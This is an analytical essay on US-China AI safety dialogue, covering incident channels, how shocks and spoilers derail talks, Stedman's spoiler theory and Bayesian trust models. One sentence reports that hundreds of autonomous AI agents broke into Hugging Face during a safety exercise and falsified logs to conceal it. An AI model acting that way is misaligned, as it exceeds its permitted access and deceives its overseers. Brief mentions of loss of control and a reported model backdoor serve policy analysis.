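# How geopolitical shocks disrupt international AI safety talks, and what sustains them

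## What the talks are about and what can disrupt them

International AI safety talks are discussions between governments, or between experts from different countries, about dangers from advanced artificial intelligence that no state can contain alone. The United States and China matter most to these talks because they lead in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In September 2026 their presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, agreed on a standing dialogue about AI and, separately, on an incident channel through which one government can warn or question the other about a serious AI event. The White House announcement called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for the technology, while the announcement from China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow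 Greater Cooperation On AI*).

Disputes over Taiwan, trade, computer chips and espionage keep interrupting contacts of this kind. Some contacts survive the interruption and some do not.

### The subjects on the table

According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, named four aims before travelling to China in November 2026: to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and open a direct line for serious incidents. These aims respond to several distinct dangers.

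One problem the talks address is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside what its operators intended. The broadcaster VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, described a recent case in which nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Another is misuse, especially by terrorists or criminals who want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, regards misuse as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Xiao, deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both governments would treat as unacceptable. A third group is social problems, such as protecting children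 and the effect of AI on jobs, where Xiao expects the least friction.

The two governments have made the most progress on nuclear command. In November 2024 their leaders agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). Two years later Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from their meeting contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

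Incident warning is harder than it sounds because someone has to decide what counts as an incident. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes defining one as a discrete event, caused by the malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system, that endangers life or property so badly that it calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes the slow deterioration of a model, and the paper would leave attacks that clearly come from a state to other mechanisms. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its companies to report incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold. The September announcement settled none of these questions. The White House gave no starting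 date, no list of triggering incidents and no account of what information would be shared, as the Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

### Why competitors talk at all

Bucknall and colleagues give four reasons why rivals have cooperated on strategic technology before. Some risks cross borders, so neither side can manage them alone. Sometimes the leader gains by sharing safety technology, as when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of Permissive Action Links, which block the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, in the early 1960s. Rivals also cooperate to make each other more predictable, as with the observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty, and to split costs, as on the International Space Station. The first three reasons apply directly to AI, but cost-sharing has little bearing because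 American and Chinese companies pay for their own models and race each other.

Predictability may be the strongest of them. Xiao describes how a government could mistake a false warning or an unintended cyber action by an AI system for a deliberate attack, and have little time to check. A call from the other government would help if it were believed.

Both governments also have more self-interested motives for talking. The newsletter Geopolitechs points out in *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* that if Washington makes its own companies submit to safety review before release, Chinese competitors catch up during the wait, so Washington has reason to want similar rules in China. Controls on dangerous models also fail if criminals can get an equivalent from the other country. Former US officials have also argued that talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and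 vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The drawback is that each delegation knows the other has come partly to learn about it.

Bucknall and colleagues describe the risks of joint safety research in more detail. Such research can make models more capable as a side effect, or help the side that is behind more than the side that is ahead. It can also expose secrets and give a hostile participant the chance to plant a hidden flaw in shared software. A government may therefore have sound reasons to decline a particular form of cooperation, and a refusal alone does not prove bad faith.

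### Who sits at the table

Diplomats classify these talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, who can commit their governments. One example, mentioned by Elmgren and Koh, is the China-UK Dialogue on AI, which the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry co-chaired. Track 2 talks are between private experts only. One example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading AI scientists. Their 2024 Beijing statement, quoted in an article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

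Track 1.5 talks bring together officials and private experts. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a dialogue that would work partly this way, with company representatives joining government technical staff in subgroups under an official coordinating group. This would address a problem Xiao calls the "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have most of the knowledge about frontier AI but governments have the power to decide.

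Moving talks to a less official track does not remove disagreement. Geopolitechs, whose author has taken part in Track 2 meetings, reports that both sides called their subject AI safety, but the Chinese participants wanted to discuss chip restrictions, content rules and copyright in training data, while the Americans wanted to discuss catastrophic risks and agents that escape control.

### Shock, spoiling and rivalry

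When talks break down, commentators tend to blame "tensions", a word that covers at least three different causes.

A geopolitical shock is a sudden event in the wider relations between states that is not part of the talks it affects, such as a military incident, new sanctions or a leader's fall. For example, when Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022 as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Beijing responded by cancelling US-China military talks, although her visit was not on their agenda. Spoiling occurs when a person or faction believes that an emerging agreement threatens its interests and acts to undermine it. Standing rivalry can prevent agreement without a shock or a spoiler, because no terms are acceptable to both sides.

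Geopolitechs reports several standing obstacles on the Chinese side. Chinese analysts suspect that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back, fear that joint testing would become a channel for espionage, and doubt that a promise from one US president would survive Congress or the next election. On the American side, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued in remarks reported by VOA that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He also argued that the modest results of September 2026 may be near the most the relationship can support. If he is right, the talks would produce little more even in a year without shocks.

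It is hard to tell shocks, spoiling and ongoing competition apart in a live case. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. This looks like a shock because it came suddenly and during an espionage scandal around the chip designer Nvidia. It could also be spoiling, since The Straits Times, in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, carried the view that divisions inside the US administration were driving the new curbs. But the newspaper also reported that the Treasury and the State Department had helped draft them, and Bessent's Treasury was promoting the AI dialogue at the same time, which fits poorly with sabotage by a faction opposed to the dialogue. The rules may instead have been one more step in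 a competition that Washington intends to win whatever else it negotiates. That explanation seems to me too simple to account for the timing, but it needs the fewest assumptions about motive.

The same test applies to Beijing, whose Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that week. If Beijing had cut off mineral exports before the leaders met, an observer could have read the move in the same three ways. The correct reading matters because each calls for a different response. Negotiators can wait out a shock or shield the talks from it. They have to win over, outvote or exclude a spoiler, and they can overcome rivalry only by changing the terms.

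### Shocks from the technology itself

Some shocks push states towards talks. A hazard shock is an accident or misuse of the technology under discussion. The usual example is the 1986 Chernobyl reactor disaster, after which states agreed on rules for reporting nuclear accidents. Geopolitechs suggests that Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, had a similar effect in 2026. Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic restricted access to it, and within weeks a US Treasury official announced that AI would be on the agenda of the next Trump-Xi summit. The link is plausible, but the inference rests mainly on timing. Mythos also doesn't fit the definition neatly, because governments were alarmed by a capability, not an accident.

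A hazard shock can turn into a geopolitical one. If an American AI agent disabled a Chinese hospital by mistake, Beijing might ask for a safety protocol or treat the event as an attack. Safety findings can also become grievances. Xiao writes that in 2026 China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, the Chinese company Alibaba banned the model internally, and US officials considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. Each measure may have had a sound technical basis, but together they made it harder for the two sides to discuss security as a shared problem.

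### How a shock reaches the talks

Cancellation is the most visible effect. After Pelosi's visit, China called off several military dialogues at once. Elmgren and Koh report that the Defense Telephone Link, a line between the two defence ministries, also went unused, although China had not formally suspended it.

A second kind of failure occurs when a channel exists but goes unanswered. According to Elmgren and Koh, calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline got no reply after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, nor after a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. In 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. His ministry said Washington had "failed to create a proper atmosphere", The Christian Science Monitor reported in *US-China conundrum*. *A Crisis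 in Communication*, published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argued that the two governments disagree about what a hotline is for. Washington sees the call as a way to stop escalation, while the Chinese ministry's explanation implies that good relations must come before a call. Hostility alone does not explain the silence, since Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times during the Cold War, according to War on the Rocks.

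In all these examples, Beijing was the side that refused, each time after an event it blamed on Washington. American officials have limited dialogue in other ways. Geopolitechs reports that the United States did not invite China to a 2024 meeting of AI safety institutes in San Francisco, and that the Trump administration showed little interest in an AI safety dialogue for most of its first year.

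Delay does more damage to a crisis call than to a treaty negotiation. The 2001 collision between US and Chinese military aircraft led to about 11 days of stalemate, and Amanda Hsiao of the International Crisis Group predicted in the South China Morning Post's *Unanswered phones, missed signals* that a repeat would take much longer to resolve. Even when relations are good, a call on the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice, and an AI agent loose on foreign networks could do its harm well within that time.

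Talks can also go ahead but accomplish little because grievances dominate the agenda. At the first official US-China AI dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans raised misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese delegation criticised US restrictions on China's AI sector. This account comes from Geopolitechs, which draws on people familiar with the meeting and reports more of the American complaints than the Chinese ones. No sudden event preceded this failure, so rivalry alone can cause grievances to dominate. A shock makes this more likely by adding a new grievance.

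The least visible effect is the withdrawal of experts or information. Nobody announces it, and officials may keep meeting on schedule after the people who understand the models have stopped coming. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that they need assurance that attending will not harm their later travel or their employers.

### Keeping the subjects apart

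Compartmentalisation means keeping one subject of talks separate from disputes over others. Its opposite, linkage, is when a government makes progress on one subject depend on another. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent's September 2026 proposal to Chinese officials left out chip export controls. Bessent made a similar separation in November, when he told CNBC that human control over military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

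The institutional arrangement, however, ties the AI talks to trade. In May, a commentary from the AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that trade negotiators were coordinating the AI talks and predicted a focus on trade-related issues such as export controls. The arrangement was practical, it said, because the trade teams meet often and have a stable channel. The link to trade gave the AI talks a way to proceed, but it also exposes them to every breakdown in trade relations.

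So far the meetings have continued. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen despite the new chip rules, and military officers from the two countries discussed unsafe encounters at sea in Shanghai on 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times in *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But both leaders had a trade truce to protect, which runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The November meeting shows that AI talks can outlast a chip dispute when both presidents want calm for other reasons, but not whether they can when one of them doesn't.

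### Too few cases

Washington and Beijing held one official meeting dedicated to AI in 2024, no official AI talks for the next two years, and a handful of exchanges since May 2026. These are too few cases to estimate how often a shock ends such talks. It is also hard to tell what caused the gap, because a new US administration, tighter chip controls and much stronger models all arrived during it. There is no public record of the incident channel being used in a crisis. Accounts of closed meetings come largely from people with a position to defend.

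Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from other fields. Research on peace processes in civil wars offers many cases of deliberate sabotage, but often an outside power could punish the saboteur, and talks between two nuclear states have no such enforcer. Formal models can show how a shock might end talks that both sides want, and under what assumptions, but not how often this happens. Statistical studies can compare hundreds of agreements and find which features are associated with lasting longer. But governments choose those features, and governments that already trust each other may choose different ones, so it is hard to tell whether the features or the trust made an agreement last.

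Experiments can isolate the effect of a single change, such as a threat or a reassurance, but few of the participants are national leaders. Expert polls record what informed people expect, and simulation games record what they do under hypothetical pressure. Histories of arms control and earlier crises come closest to the real setting and let a reader follow decisions day by day, but historians write more about dramatic failures than about meetings that went ahead as planned. Unofficial dialogues and summits can show whether contact continues when governments stop talking. Technical work on verification, which means checking that the other side keeps an agreement, addresses only how much each state could still confirm on its own after the other stops responding.

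## Spoiler theory: who undermines negotiations and how they are managed

Political scientists have studied the sabotage of negotiations mainly in civil wars, where more people can die after the sabotage than in the earlier fighting. About 300,000 people died in Angola after a rebel leader rejected an election result in 1992. In Rwanda in 1994, extremists who opposed a peace accord killed more than 800,000 people in less than three months. Stephen John Stedman, a political scientist at Stanford University, built spoiler theory from cases like these.

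### What counts as a spoiler

*Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman, 1997) defines spoilers as leaders and parties who believe that a negotiated peace threatens their power, worldview and interests, and who "use violence to undermine attempts to achieve it". A slightly different version of the paper (Stedman, 2000) specifies that spoilers exist only after at least two warring parties have publicly committed themselves to a pact or signed a comprehensive agreement.

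He sorted spoiler problems along four dimensions: position, number, type and locus. Position means whether the spoiler is inside or outside the agreement. An inside spoiler signs but then fails to carry out key obligations. It usually does so by stealth, because it wants the process to continue for as long as it gains strength from it. An outside spoiler never joined, by choice or because others excluded it, and tends to attack openly, for example by assassinating moderates. The number of spoilers matters because pressure on one can embolden another.

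Most of the later debate concerns the types of spoiler. A limited spoiler has a limited goal, such as recognition, a share of power or safety for its followers, but may refuse to compromise on it. A total spoiler wants exclusive power, will not change its aims, and signs agreements only as a tactic. A greedy spoiler wants more when the likely losses and risks are low, and less when they are high.

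Locus means whether the leader or the followers drive the obstruction. If the leader does, a change of leader can change the party's type. Stedman's example is Zimbabwe, where a settlement became possible only after Abel Muzorewa replaced Ian Smith. If the followers do, a leader who wants peace may be too frightened of them to deliver it.

Stedman thought that the parties to a civil war differ in their motives, and asked his readers whether they would rather lose a civil war to Nelson Mandela or to Mao Zedong. He was arguing against two simpler accounts. In one, every party acts out of fear that its enemy will destroy it once it disarms, so outside guarantees should remedy any breach. In the other, every party wants total power.

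### Matching the response to the spoiler

Stedman addresses the theory to custodians, his word for outside actors that oversee a peace agreement. In the 1990s the custodian was usually the United Nations. He found that custodians used three strategies.

Inducement means giving the spoiler what it wants: protection if it claims to be afraid, benefits if it claims unfair treatment, or recognition if it claims its cause is just. Stedman called this the "default mode" because custodians use it without asking whether it suits the particular spoiler. Socialisation means setting standards of acceptable behaviour, rewarding and punishing the spoiler by those standards, and continuing to argue for them. Coercion includes threats and military force, but custodians more often used two milder versions. In the "departing train" version, the custodian declares the spoiler's demands illegitimate and announces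 that the process will go ahead on schedule with or without the spoiler. In the other, the custodian threatens to withdraw unless the parties comply.

Stedman recommended inducement for a limited spoiler, provided the other parties can accept its demands. A greedy spoiler needs a long effort at socialisation that combines rewards and penalties. Rewards alone encourage it to demand more, and penalties alone ignore its legitimate fears for its security. Concessions only strengthen a total spoiler, and it will call any bluff. Threatening to withdraw is worse, since the spoiler wants the custodian gone. The remaining options are to defeat it by force, which few custodians will attempt, or to use the "departing train" strategy, in which the process goes ahead without it.

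### Mozambique, Angola, Cambodia and Rwanda

In Mozambique, the custodian of the peace process, UN representative Aldo Ajello, diagnosed the spoiler correctly. RENAMO, a guerrilla movement notorious for massacres and child soldiers, signed a peace agreement in October 1992 and then stalled. At first it could blame the late arrival of UN peacekeepers, but it continued to boycott the process for three months after they came. Ajello learned from the accord's mediators that RENAMO's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, badly wanted recognition as a nationalist who had fought for democracy. Ajello used a 15 million dollar fund to help turn the movement into a political party, releasing the money as it complied. Neighbouring heads of government received Dhlakama as a national leader.

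The payments also encouraged Dhlakama to keep asking for more. Ajello's threat to withdraw worked briefly but lost credibility as the UN's spending on the mission rose to 800 million dollars. When RENAMO tried to boycott the 1994 election, diplomats from Zimbabwe and South Africa warned Dhlakama that they would not accept a boycott. He rejoined the election, lost, and took his party into parliament.

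Jonas Savimbi, leader of the Angolan rebel movement UNITA, lost an election too and went back to war. The 1991 peace agreement offered nothing to the loser. Before the vote, a senior aide defected and told Washington of a plan to seize the country by force. Savimbi won about 40 percent of the presidential vote against the incumbent's 49.5 percent, alleged fraud and launched attacks across the countryside. American diplomats in Angola believed he wanted complete power and urged an ultimatum backed by force. But officials in Washington, some of whom had worked with him for years, believed he wanted a better deal and pressed the elected government to share power. Savimbi took this as permission to keep fighting. He returned to negotiations only in November 1993, after the government's army had rearmed and pushed him back and the UN had imposed sanctions.

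Stedman counted Cambodia twice, once as a success and once as a failure. The Khmer Rouge, who had caused nearly two million deaths while in power, signed the Paris accords of 1991 and then refused to disarm. Yasushi Akashi, the head of the UN mission, first looked into their demands and found that they wanted all ethnic Vietnamese expelled and the existing administration dismantled, which would have wrecked the agreement. He rejected the demands but let the Khmer Rouge know they could still rejoin the process, and went ahead with an election in May 1993. China and Thailand, the movement's former backers, supported the timetable. UN commanders moved their troops to guard the vote and also used soldiers from the other factions. The Khmer Rouge stepped up their attacks but did not stop the election, and the movement broke apart in 1996 and 1997.

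The incumbent government, known as the State of Cambodia, was also a spoiler, but from inside the peace process. It murdered and intimidated opponents throughout the campaign. Akashi did little about it, since there could be no election without that government. When it lost the election, its officials threatened secession and organised riots, and the UN accepted a deal that gave it more power than its vote had earned. In July 1997 it attacked its coalition partner and drove the partner's leader into exile.

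In Rwanda, the UN recognized only one of two spoilers, President Juvenal Habyarimana. He had signed the 1993 Arusha accords with a mainly Tutsi rebel force but would not install the transitional government that the accords required. The other spoiler was the CDR, a party of Hutu extremists outside the accords. In January 1994 the commander of the UN force, General Romeo Dallaire, cabled headquarters that an informant had described militias trained for genocide and a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers. Headquarters told him to search for weapons only together with local authorities, some of whom the warning implicated. American officials saw no split between the president and the extremists, so they concentrated on him. On 5 April the Security Council warned that the UN would leave if the parties did not comply. Habyarimana gave in the next day. Assassins killed him that night, and the extremists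 began the genocide.

Stedman sees Habyarimana as a limited spoiler who was afraid of his own followers. The UN's threat to withdraw swayed him, but the CDR, a total spoiler, learned from it that the UN was barely committed to staying.

### How much the cases prove

Stedman studied only five episodes and called his findings provisional. All five took place after the Cold War with the UN as chief custodian, and some of the same UN staff worked on more than one. They provide no test of military force or a direct ultimatum against a spoiler.

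A deeper difficulty is that Stedman alone assigned the types, already knowing how each case ended. He says that he relied on evidence of intentions at the time, but he classifies Savimbi as greedy while also writing that Savimbi defined the conflict in all-or-nothing terms, which is close to Stedman's definition of a total spoiler. Habyarimana's type became clear only when he yielded to the threat. A custodian who needs to know a spoiler's type to choose a strategy may therefore learn it only by trying one.

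The finding that external unity matters is more secure, because it does not depend on inferring anyone's motives. In Mozambique, and in Cambodia against the Khmer Rouge, the outside powers agreed on which demands were legitimate, and the spoiler's former patrons had stopped helping. In Rwanda and Angola the outside powers disagreed, and French arms reached Rwanda in January 1994 in breach of the accords.

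Stedman also traced misdiagnosis to habits inside the custodians' organisations. Officials with old ties to a spoiler believed its version of events. Mediators, whose job was to negotiate, assumed that every dispute was negotiable. Missions narrowed their aims to one visible achievement, usually an election, and then tolerated almost anything that kept it on schedule. Diplomats who have promised their leaders a successful summit can be tempted to do the same.

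### Critics of the typology

Several critics think Stedman misidentified the cause of spoiling. According to Pearlman's summary in *Spoiling Inside and Out*, Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major argue that spoilers emerge when shifts in the balance of power create an opportunity. On this view, a custodian should worry more about what a leader could get away with than about what he wants.

Stedman's own cases give his critics some evidence. Savimbi had a disciplined army, a demoralised opponent and an income from diamonds, while Dhlakama had a few thousand soldiers in reserve and no money of his own. Stedman reports all of this but treats personality as a key variable. Although he wrote before these critics, he had already objected to the trend of explaining everything leaders do in civil wars by their situation. The two cases cannot settle whether personality or situation matters more, because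 Savimbi had both the greater ambition and the better opportunity.

Marie-Joëlle Zahar, a political scientist at the University of Montreal, objects that groups change type. Stedman allowed for this when a leader falls, and he defined the greedy type as having aims that shift. But if a party that compromises and a party that escalates can both be greedy, the label predicts little until someone specifies how much a party must stand to lose before it reduces its aims.

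*Challenges to peacebuilding* (Newman and Richmond, 2006) disputes the definition of a spoiler. It counts any actor that uses "violence or other means" to disrupt a settlement, including outside states, diasporas and multinational companies. It also describes "devious objectives", where a party joins talks to gain time, recognition or money, or to escape sanctions, without intending to compromise. Trust-building is wasted on such a party. Stedman himself made that point about sides that have decided to return to war, as quoted in E-International Relations' *Reconciling Actor-Based and Context-Based Theories*.

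Newman and Richmond broaden the term "spoiler" but distrust it. They argue that calling someone a spoiler may be a political act that serves one side of the conflict or an outside power, because using the label assumes the process is fair. Their companion article, *Peace Building and Spoilers* (2006), adds that a party may have rational objections to the terms and may want to improve the agreement, and that spoiling can even be a sign of progress. Reiter's *Fighting Over Peace* similarly finds that spoiling often exposes flaws in an agreement and pushes the parties to recommit to it.

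Stedman would concede part of this criticism. He wanted custodians to judge which demands were fair, and thought that a custodian who stays silent during an attack has still made a judgment. His position depends on having a judge whom most of the parties accept, and without one the criticism is hard to answer.

Pearlman, a political scientist at Northwestern University, draws on Palestinian politics to argue that spoilers are often fighting rivals in their own camp. Hamas opposed peace with Israel throughout the 1990s, but its violence rose and fell with Palestinian opinion. It held back when 87 percent of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza supported the Madrid peace conference, and became more militant when talks disappointed Palestinians. After bombings in February and March 1996 killed 57 people, about 70 percent of Palestinians opposed the attacks, and Hamas turned towards social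 work. Classifying spoilers by their aims cannot explain these swings, because Hamas's aims stayed the same. Hamas also used attacks to warn Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, against excluding it from politics.

Pearlman applies the same reasoning to those who make peace. The leading faction gains recognition and resources from representing its side in talks, so it has reasons to negotiate even when a settlement is unlikely. Weaker factions have the most to lose from talks that exclude them. She expects such motives to dominate where a group has no settled way of deciding who speaks for it. *Spoilers at the table*, an abstract for a conference talk in January 2027, focuses instead on timing, arguing that particular stages of a negotiation can encourage spoiling if armed groups doubt that the state will keep its word.

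### Spoiling without violence

In a democracy, opponents of a negotiation have legal ways to stop it. In 2005 Sri Lanka's Supreme Court suspended key parts of an agreement to share tsunami aid with the Tamil Tiger rebels, after legislators who opposed the deal challenged it. In October 2016 Colombian voters narrowly rejected a peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas, following a campaign against it led by a former president. The campaign delayed and changed the agreement but did not stop it, because the negotiators revised the text and Congress approved it the next month.

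Legislators can also address the other side directly. In March 2015, 47 US senators told Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke a nuclear agreement. Supporters of the talks called the letter sabotage, but its warning proved accurate when Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018. A statement can be both a tactic to undermine talks and a fair description of their weakness.

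Leaks to the press can also undermine negotiations. In July 1971, during the strategic arms talks with Moscow, The New York Times published details of the American position. The talks survived and produced a treaty the following year. Such a leak might come from an opponent of the talks, an official trying to win an internal argument, or someone who thinks the public should know.

Spoilers are harder to identify in these examples than under Stedman's definition, which requires violence. With his definition, an observer can start from an attack and then ask about motive. Courts, legislatures and newspapers are entitled to obstruct a government's plans, so obstruction alone doesn't show that they are spoilers, and an observer has to establish their intent.

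### Who could spoil AI talks

By Stedman's threshold, there was little to spoil until the United States and China made a public commitment. They made a narrow one in November 2024, in their statement on nuclear weapons, and a broader one in September 2026. Officials who resisted AI talks between those dates were mostly opposing the start of a process.

His cases suggest two tests for telling sabotage from disagreement. The first, from Mozambique, is to remove the stated reason for an objection and see whether the objection goes away. The second, from Cambodia, is to ask whether any agreement could survive if the party got exactly what it demanded. Suspicious timing is weaker evidence, because officials have many reasons for acting in a given week. The table applies the typology and these tests to the people and states most likely to obstruct the talks. The types it assigns are guesses about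 interests and do not describe what any particular agency or company has done.

| Possible spoiler | Position and likely type | What would suggest spoiling | What would suggest honest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency that favours tighter export controls | Inside a participating government; limited | It hides a new measure from its own negotiators and releases it to wreck a meeting | It held the same view before the talks and consults the negotiators |
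| Legislators | Outside the talks; limited or greedy | They add a new condition each time the government meets the last one | They name their conditions and vote for a deal that meets them |
| AI developers that profit from a race | Outside; greedy | They praise safety talks in public and lobby in private against every reporting rule | They object to exposing a particular secret and offer another way to report |
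| Chip sellers | Outside; greedy | They help customers evade an agreed count of chips | They oppose the count openly and comply with it |
| Security services | Inside a participating government; limited | They hold a spying case back and publicise it on the eve of a meeting | They act when the investigation is ready, whatever the diplomatic calendar |
| Excluded states | Outside; limited or greedy | They offer developers a refuge from limits that others have accepted | They ask to join or propose different terms |
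| Leader who stalls inside the talks | Inside; any type | He keeps cheap promises, avoids costly ones and uses the delay to gain ground | He stalls on one obligation and moves once the other side meets his concern |

Timing alone cannot settle whether the chip rule of November 2026 was sabotage. Internal evidence could, if it showed whether anyone chose the date to damage the leaders' meeting and whether the officials preparing that meeting objected.

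Companies can have commercial reasons both to support and to oppose negotiations. A company that sells chips to China gains from better relations and may welcome talks until negotiators discuss tracking every chip it has sold. A leading developer might support an incident channel but resist limits on training, or support limits that would bind its competitors more than itself. Calling such a company a spoiler adds little to saying that it has interests, and it matters more whether the company accepts a rule adopted over its objections.

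Security services can damage talks without intending to. Chinese intelligence officers may steal model designs, and American ones may break into Chinese networks, because collecting secrets is their standing task. When the other side discovers the operation, the talks suffer just as they would from sabotage. Such harm could be called "accidental spoiling", a phrase from the title of Roger Mac Ginty's chapter on Northern Ireland in Newman and Richmond's book. Remedies aimed at saboteurs would not prevent it. Political leaders would instead have to order their own services to avoid certain targets or to hold off for a time.

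States excluded from AI talks could act much like the outside patrons that Stedman found kept spoilers supplied in civil wars. *State Intervention, External Spoilers, and the Durability of Peace Agreements* argues that states which intervened in a civil war continue to influence their wartime ally after the agreement. If Washington and Beijing agreed to limits on AI training, a third country with large data centres could sell computing power to developers who wanted to evade the limits. But a country that had no say in the limits could reasonably refuse to enforce them, and Newman and Richmond criticise the habit of treating such refusals as spoiling.

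The motives of a leader who stalls are the hardest to judge. Beijing might keep a dialogue going to delay chip controls, and Washington might do so to learn about Chinese models. Either leader might instead be sincere but held back by hard-liners at home, as Habyarimana was. The lack of a starting date for the incident channel isn't evidence of intent either way, since delays of some months are normal for such arrangements. There would be some reason to suspect deliberate stalling if one side's technical staff settled their part while the other's repeatedly arrived without instructions.

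Foreign observers see more of the disputes within Washington than within Beijing, which biases all of these judgements. Americans oppose their government's policy in hearings, lawsuits and leaks, but disagreement among Chinese ministries rarely becomes public, so observers tend to read a Chinese refusal as the will of the whole state. A fair comparison cannot assume that Chinese ministries agree because they are quiet, or that Americans who dissent publicly are trying to sabotage talks. Whether an agency would withdraw its warning if a competent technical check cleared the model should be the test both when China's vulnerability database reports a backdoor in an American model and when US officials propose extra reviews of Chinese ones.

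Pearlman's argument partly applies here. In both countries it is clear who speaks for the state, so the contest she describes should be weaker than among the Palestinian factions. It is less clear who controls AI policy within each government. Because trade negotiators control the AI talks, other ministries may have a reason to resist the talks regardless of their content, and the trade teams have a reason to defend them even if they achieve little.

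### No war, no custodian, little violence

Savimbi left the peace process because he believed he could conquer Angola. A government that abandons AI talks has no war to return to and continues building models, as it did during the talks. Neither side has so far had to give up anything comparable to an army, so opponents gain little by wrecking the talks, which may explain why there has been so little opposition. An agreement that limited training or opened data centres to inspectors would give opponents more to gain, and could attract some who now have no reason to act.

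The talks also lack a custodian, so there is no judge whom both governments would accept if it declared a demand illegitimate. The "departing train" strategy, which warns a spoiler that the process will go on without it, might still work against a company or a small state. It cannot work against either of the two main powers, because an agreement on frontier AI that one of them ignored would leave out much of what it was meant to control. Each government would have to manage the spoilers in its own ranks, and Stedman expressly did not address how domestic parties committed to peace might do that. Pearlman's advice to heal divisions within a camp is more relevant, though she wrote it for movements without a state.

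Threatening to withdraw does work as a strategy in AI safety talks, but it has the same dangers there. A government that suspends talks to punish the other side for a shock is using the method the UN used in Rwanda. Suspension hurts the officials on the other side who argued for dialogue and rewards those who wanted it to end. It can bring results when everyone on the other side values the talks, but China's past suspensions of military contacts and any American refusal to meet should both be examined for whom they weaken.

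The scarcity of violence also changes which mistakes are likely. In Rwanda and Angola, the custodians were too generous to people who were planning or waging war, and the deaths exposed the error. Two governments that suspect each other can more easily make the opposite error. Stedman warned that if a limited spoiler keeps obstructing, its opponent may come to see it as a total spoiler, whom no concession will satisfy. If Washington came to see Beijing that way, or Beijing came to see Washington that way, it would stop making offers, including the one that might have addressed a real fear.

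## Formal models: why a shock can end talks that both sides want

Talks can collapse without anyone trying to wreck them. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers three explanations. An incident can destroy one government's trust in the other. A government that merely expects shocks may conclude that the benefits of restraint don't justify the sacrifice. And when power is shifting fast, even a sincere promise may be unreliable, because the government that made it will later have good reason to break it. Nobody has measured the quantities in these models for Washington and Beijing, so the numbers in the worked examples are illustrative.

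### Lost trust

Extremists can sabotage a peace process because the moderates who negotiate it are unsure whether to trust each other. *Sabotaging the Peace* (Kydd and Walter, 2002) models this as a game. One side must decide whether to go ahead with an agreement without knowing whether the other side's moderates intend to keep it. When extremists attack, the targeted side has to judge what the attack implies about those moderates.

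The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability after new evidence. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 60% chance that Beijing is committed to an agreement. It also thinks the chance of a hostile incident, such as a break-in to an American AI company's network, is 20% if Beijing is committed and 60% if it is not. In 100 such situations, Beijing would be committed in 60, and 12 of those would bring an incident. It would be uncommitted in the other 40, and 24 of those would bring one. Beijing is therefore committed in only 12 of the 36 situations with an incident, so when one happens, Washington's trust falls from 60% to 33%.

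Now suppose Washington believes that even a committed Beijing cannot control its hardliners, and so puts the probability of an incident in that case at 0.5. Incidents would then happen in 30 of the 60 situations where Beijing is committed and, as before, in 24 of the other 40. Trust falls only to 30 out of 54, or 0.56, because the same incident is now weaker evidence of what Beijing intends.

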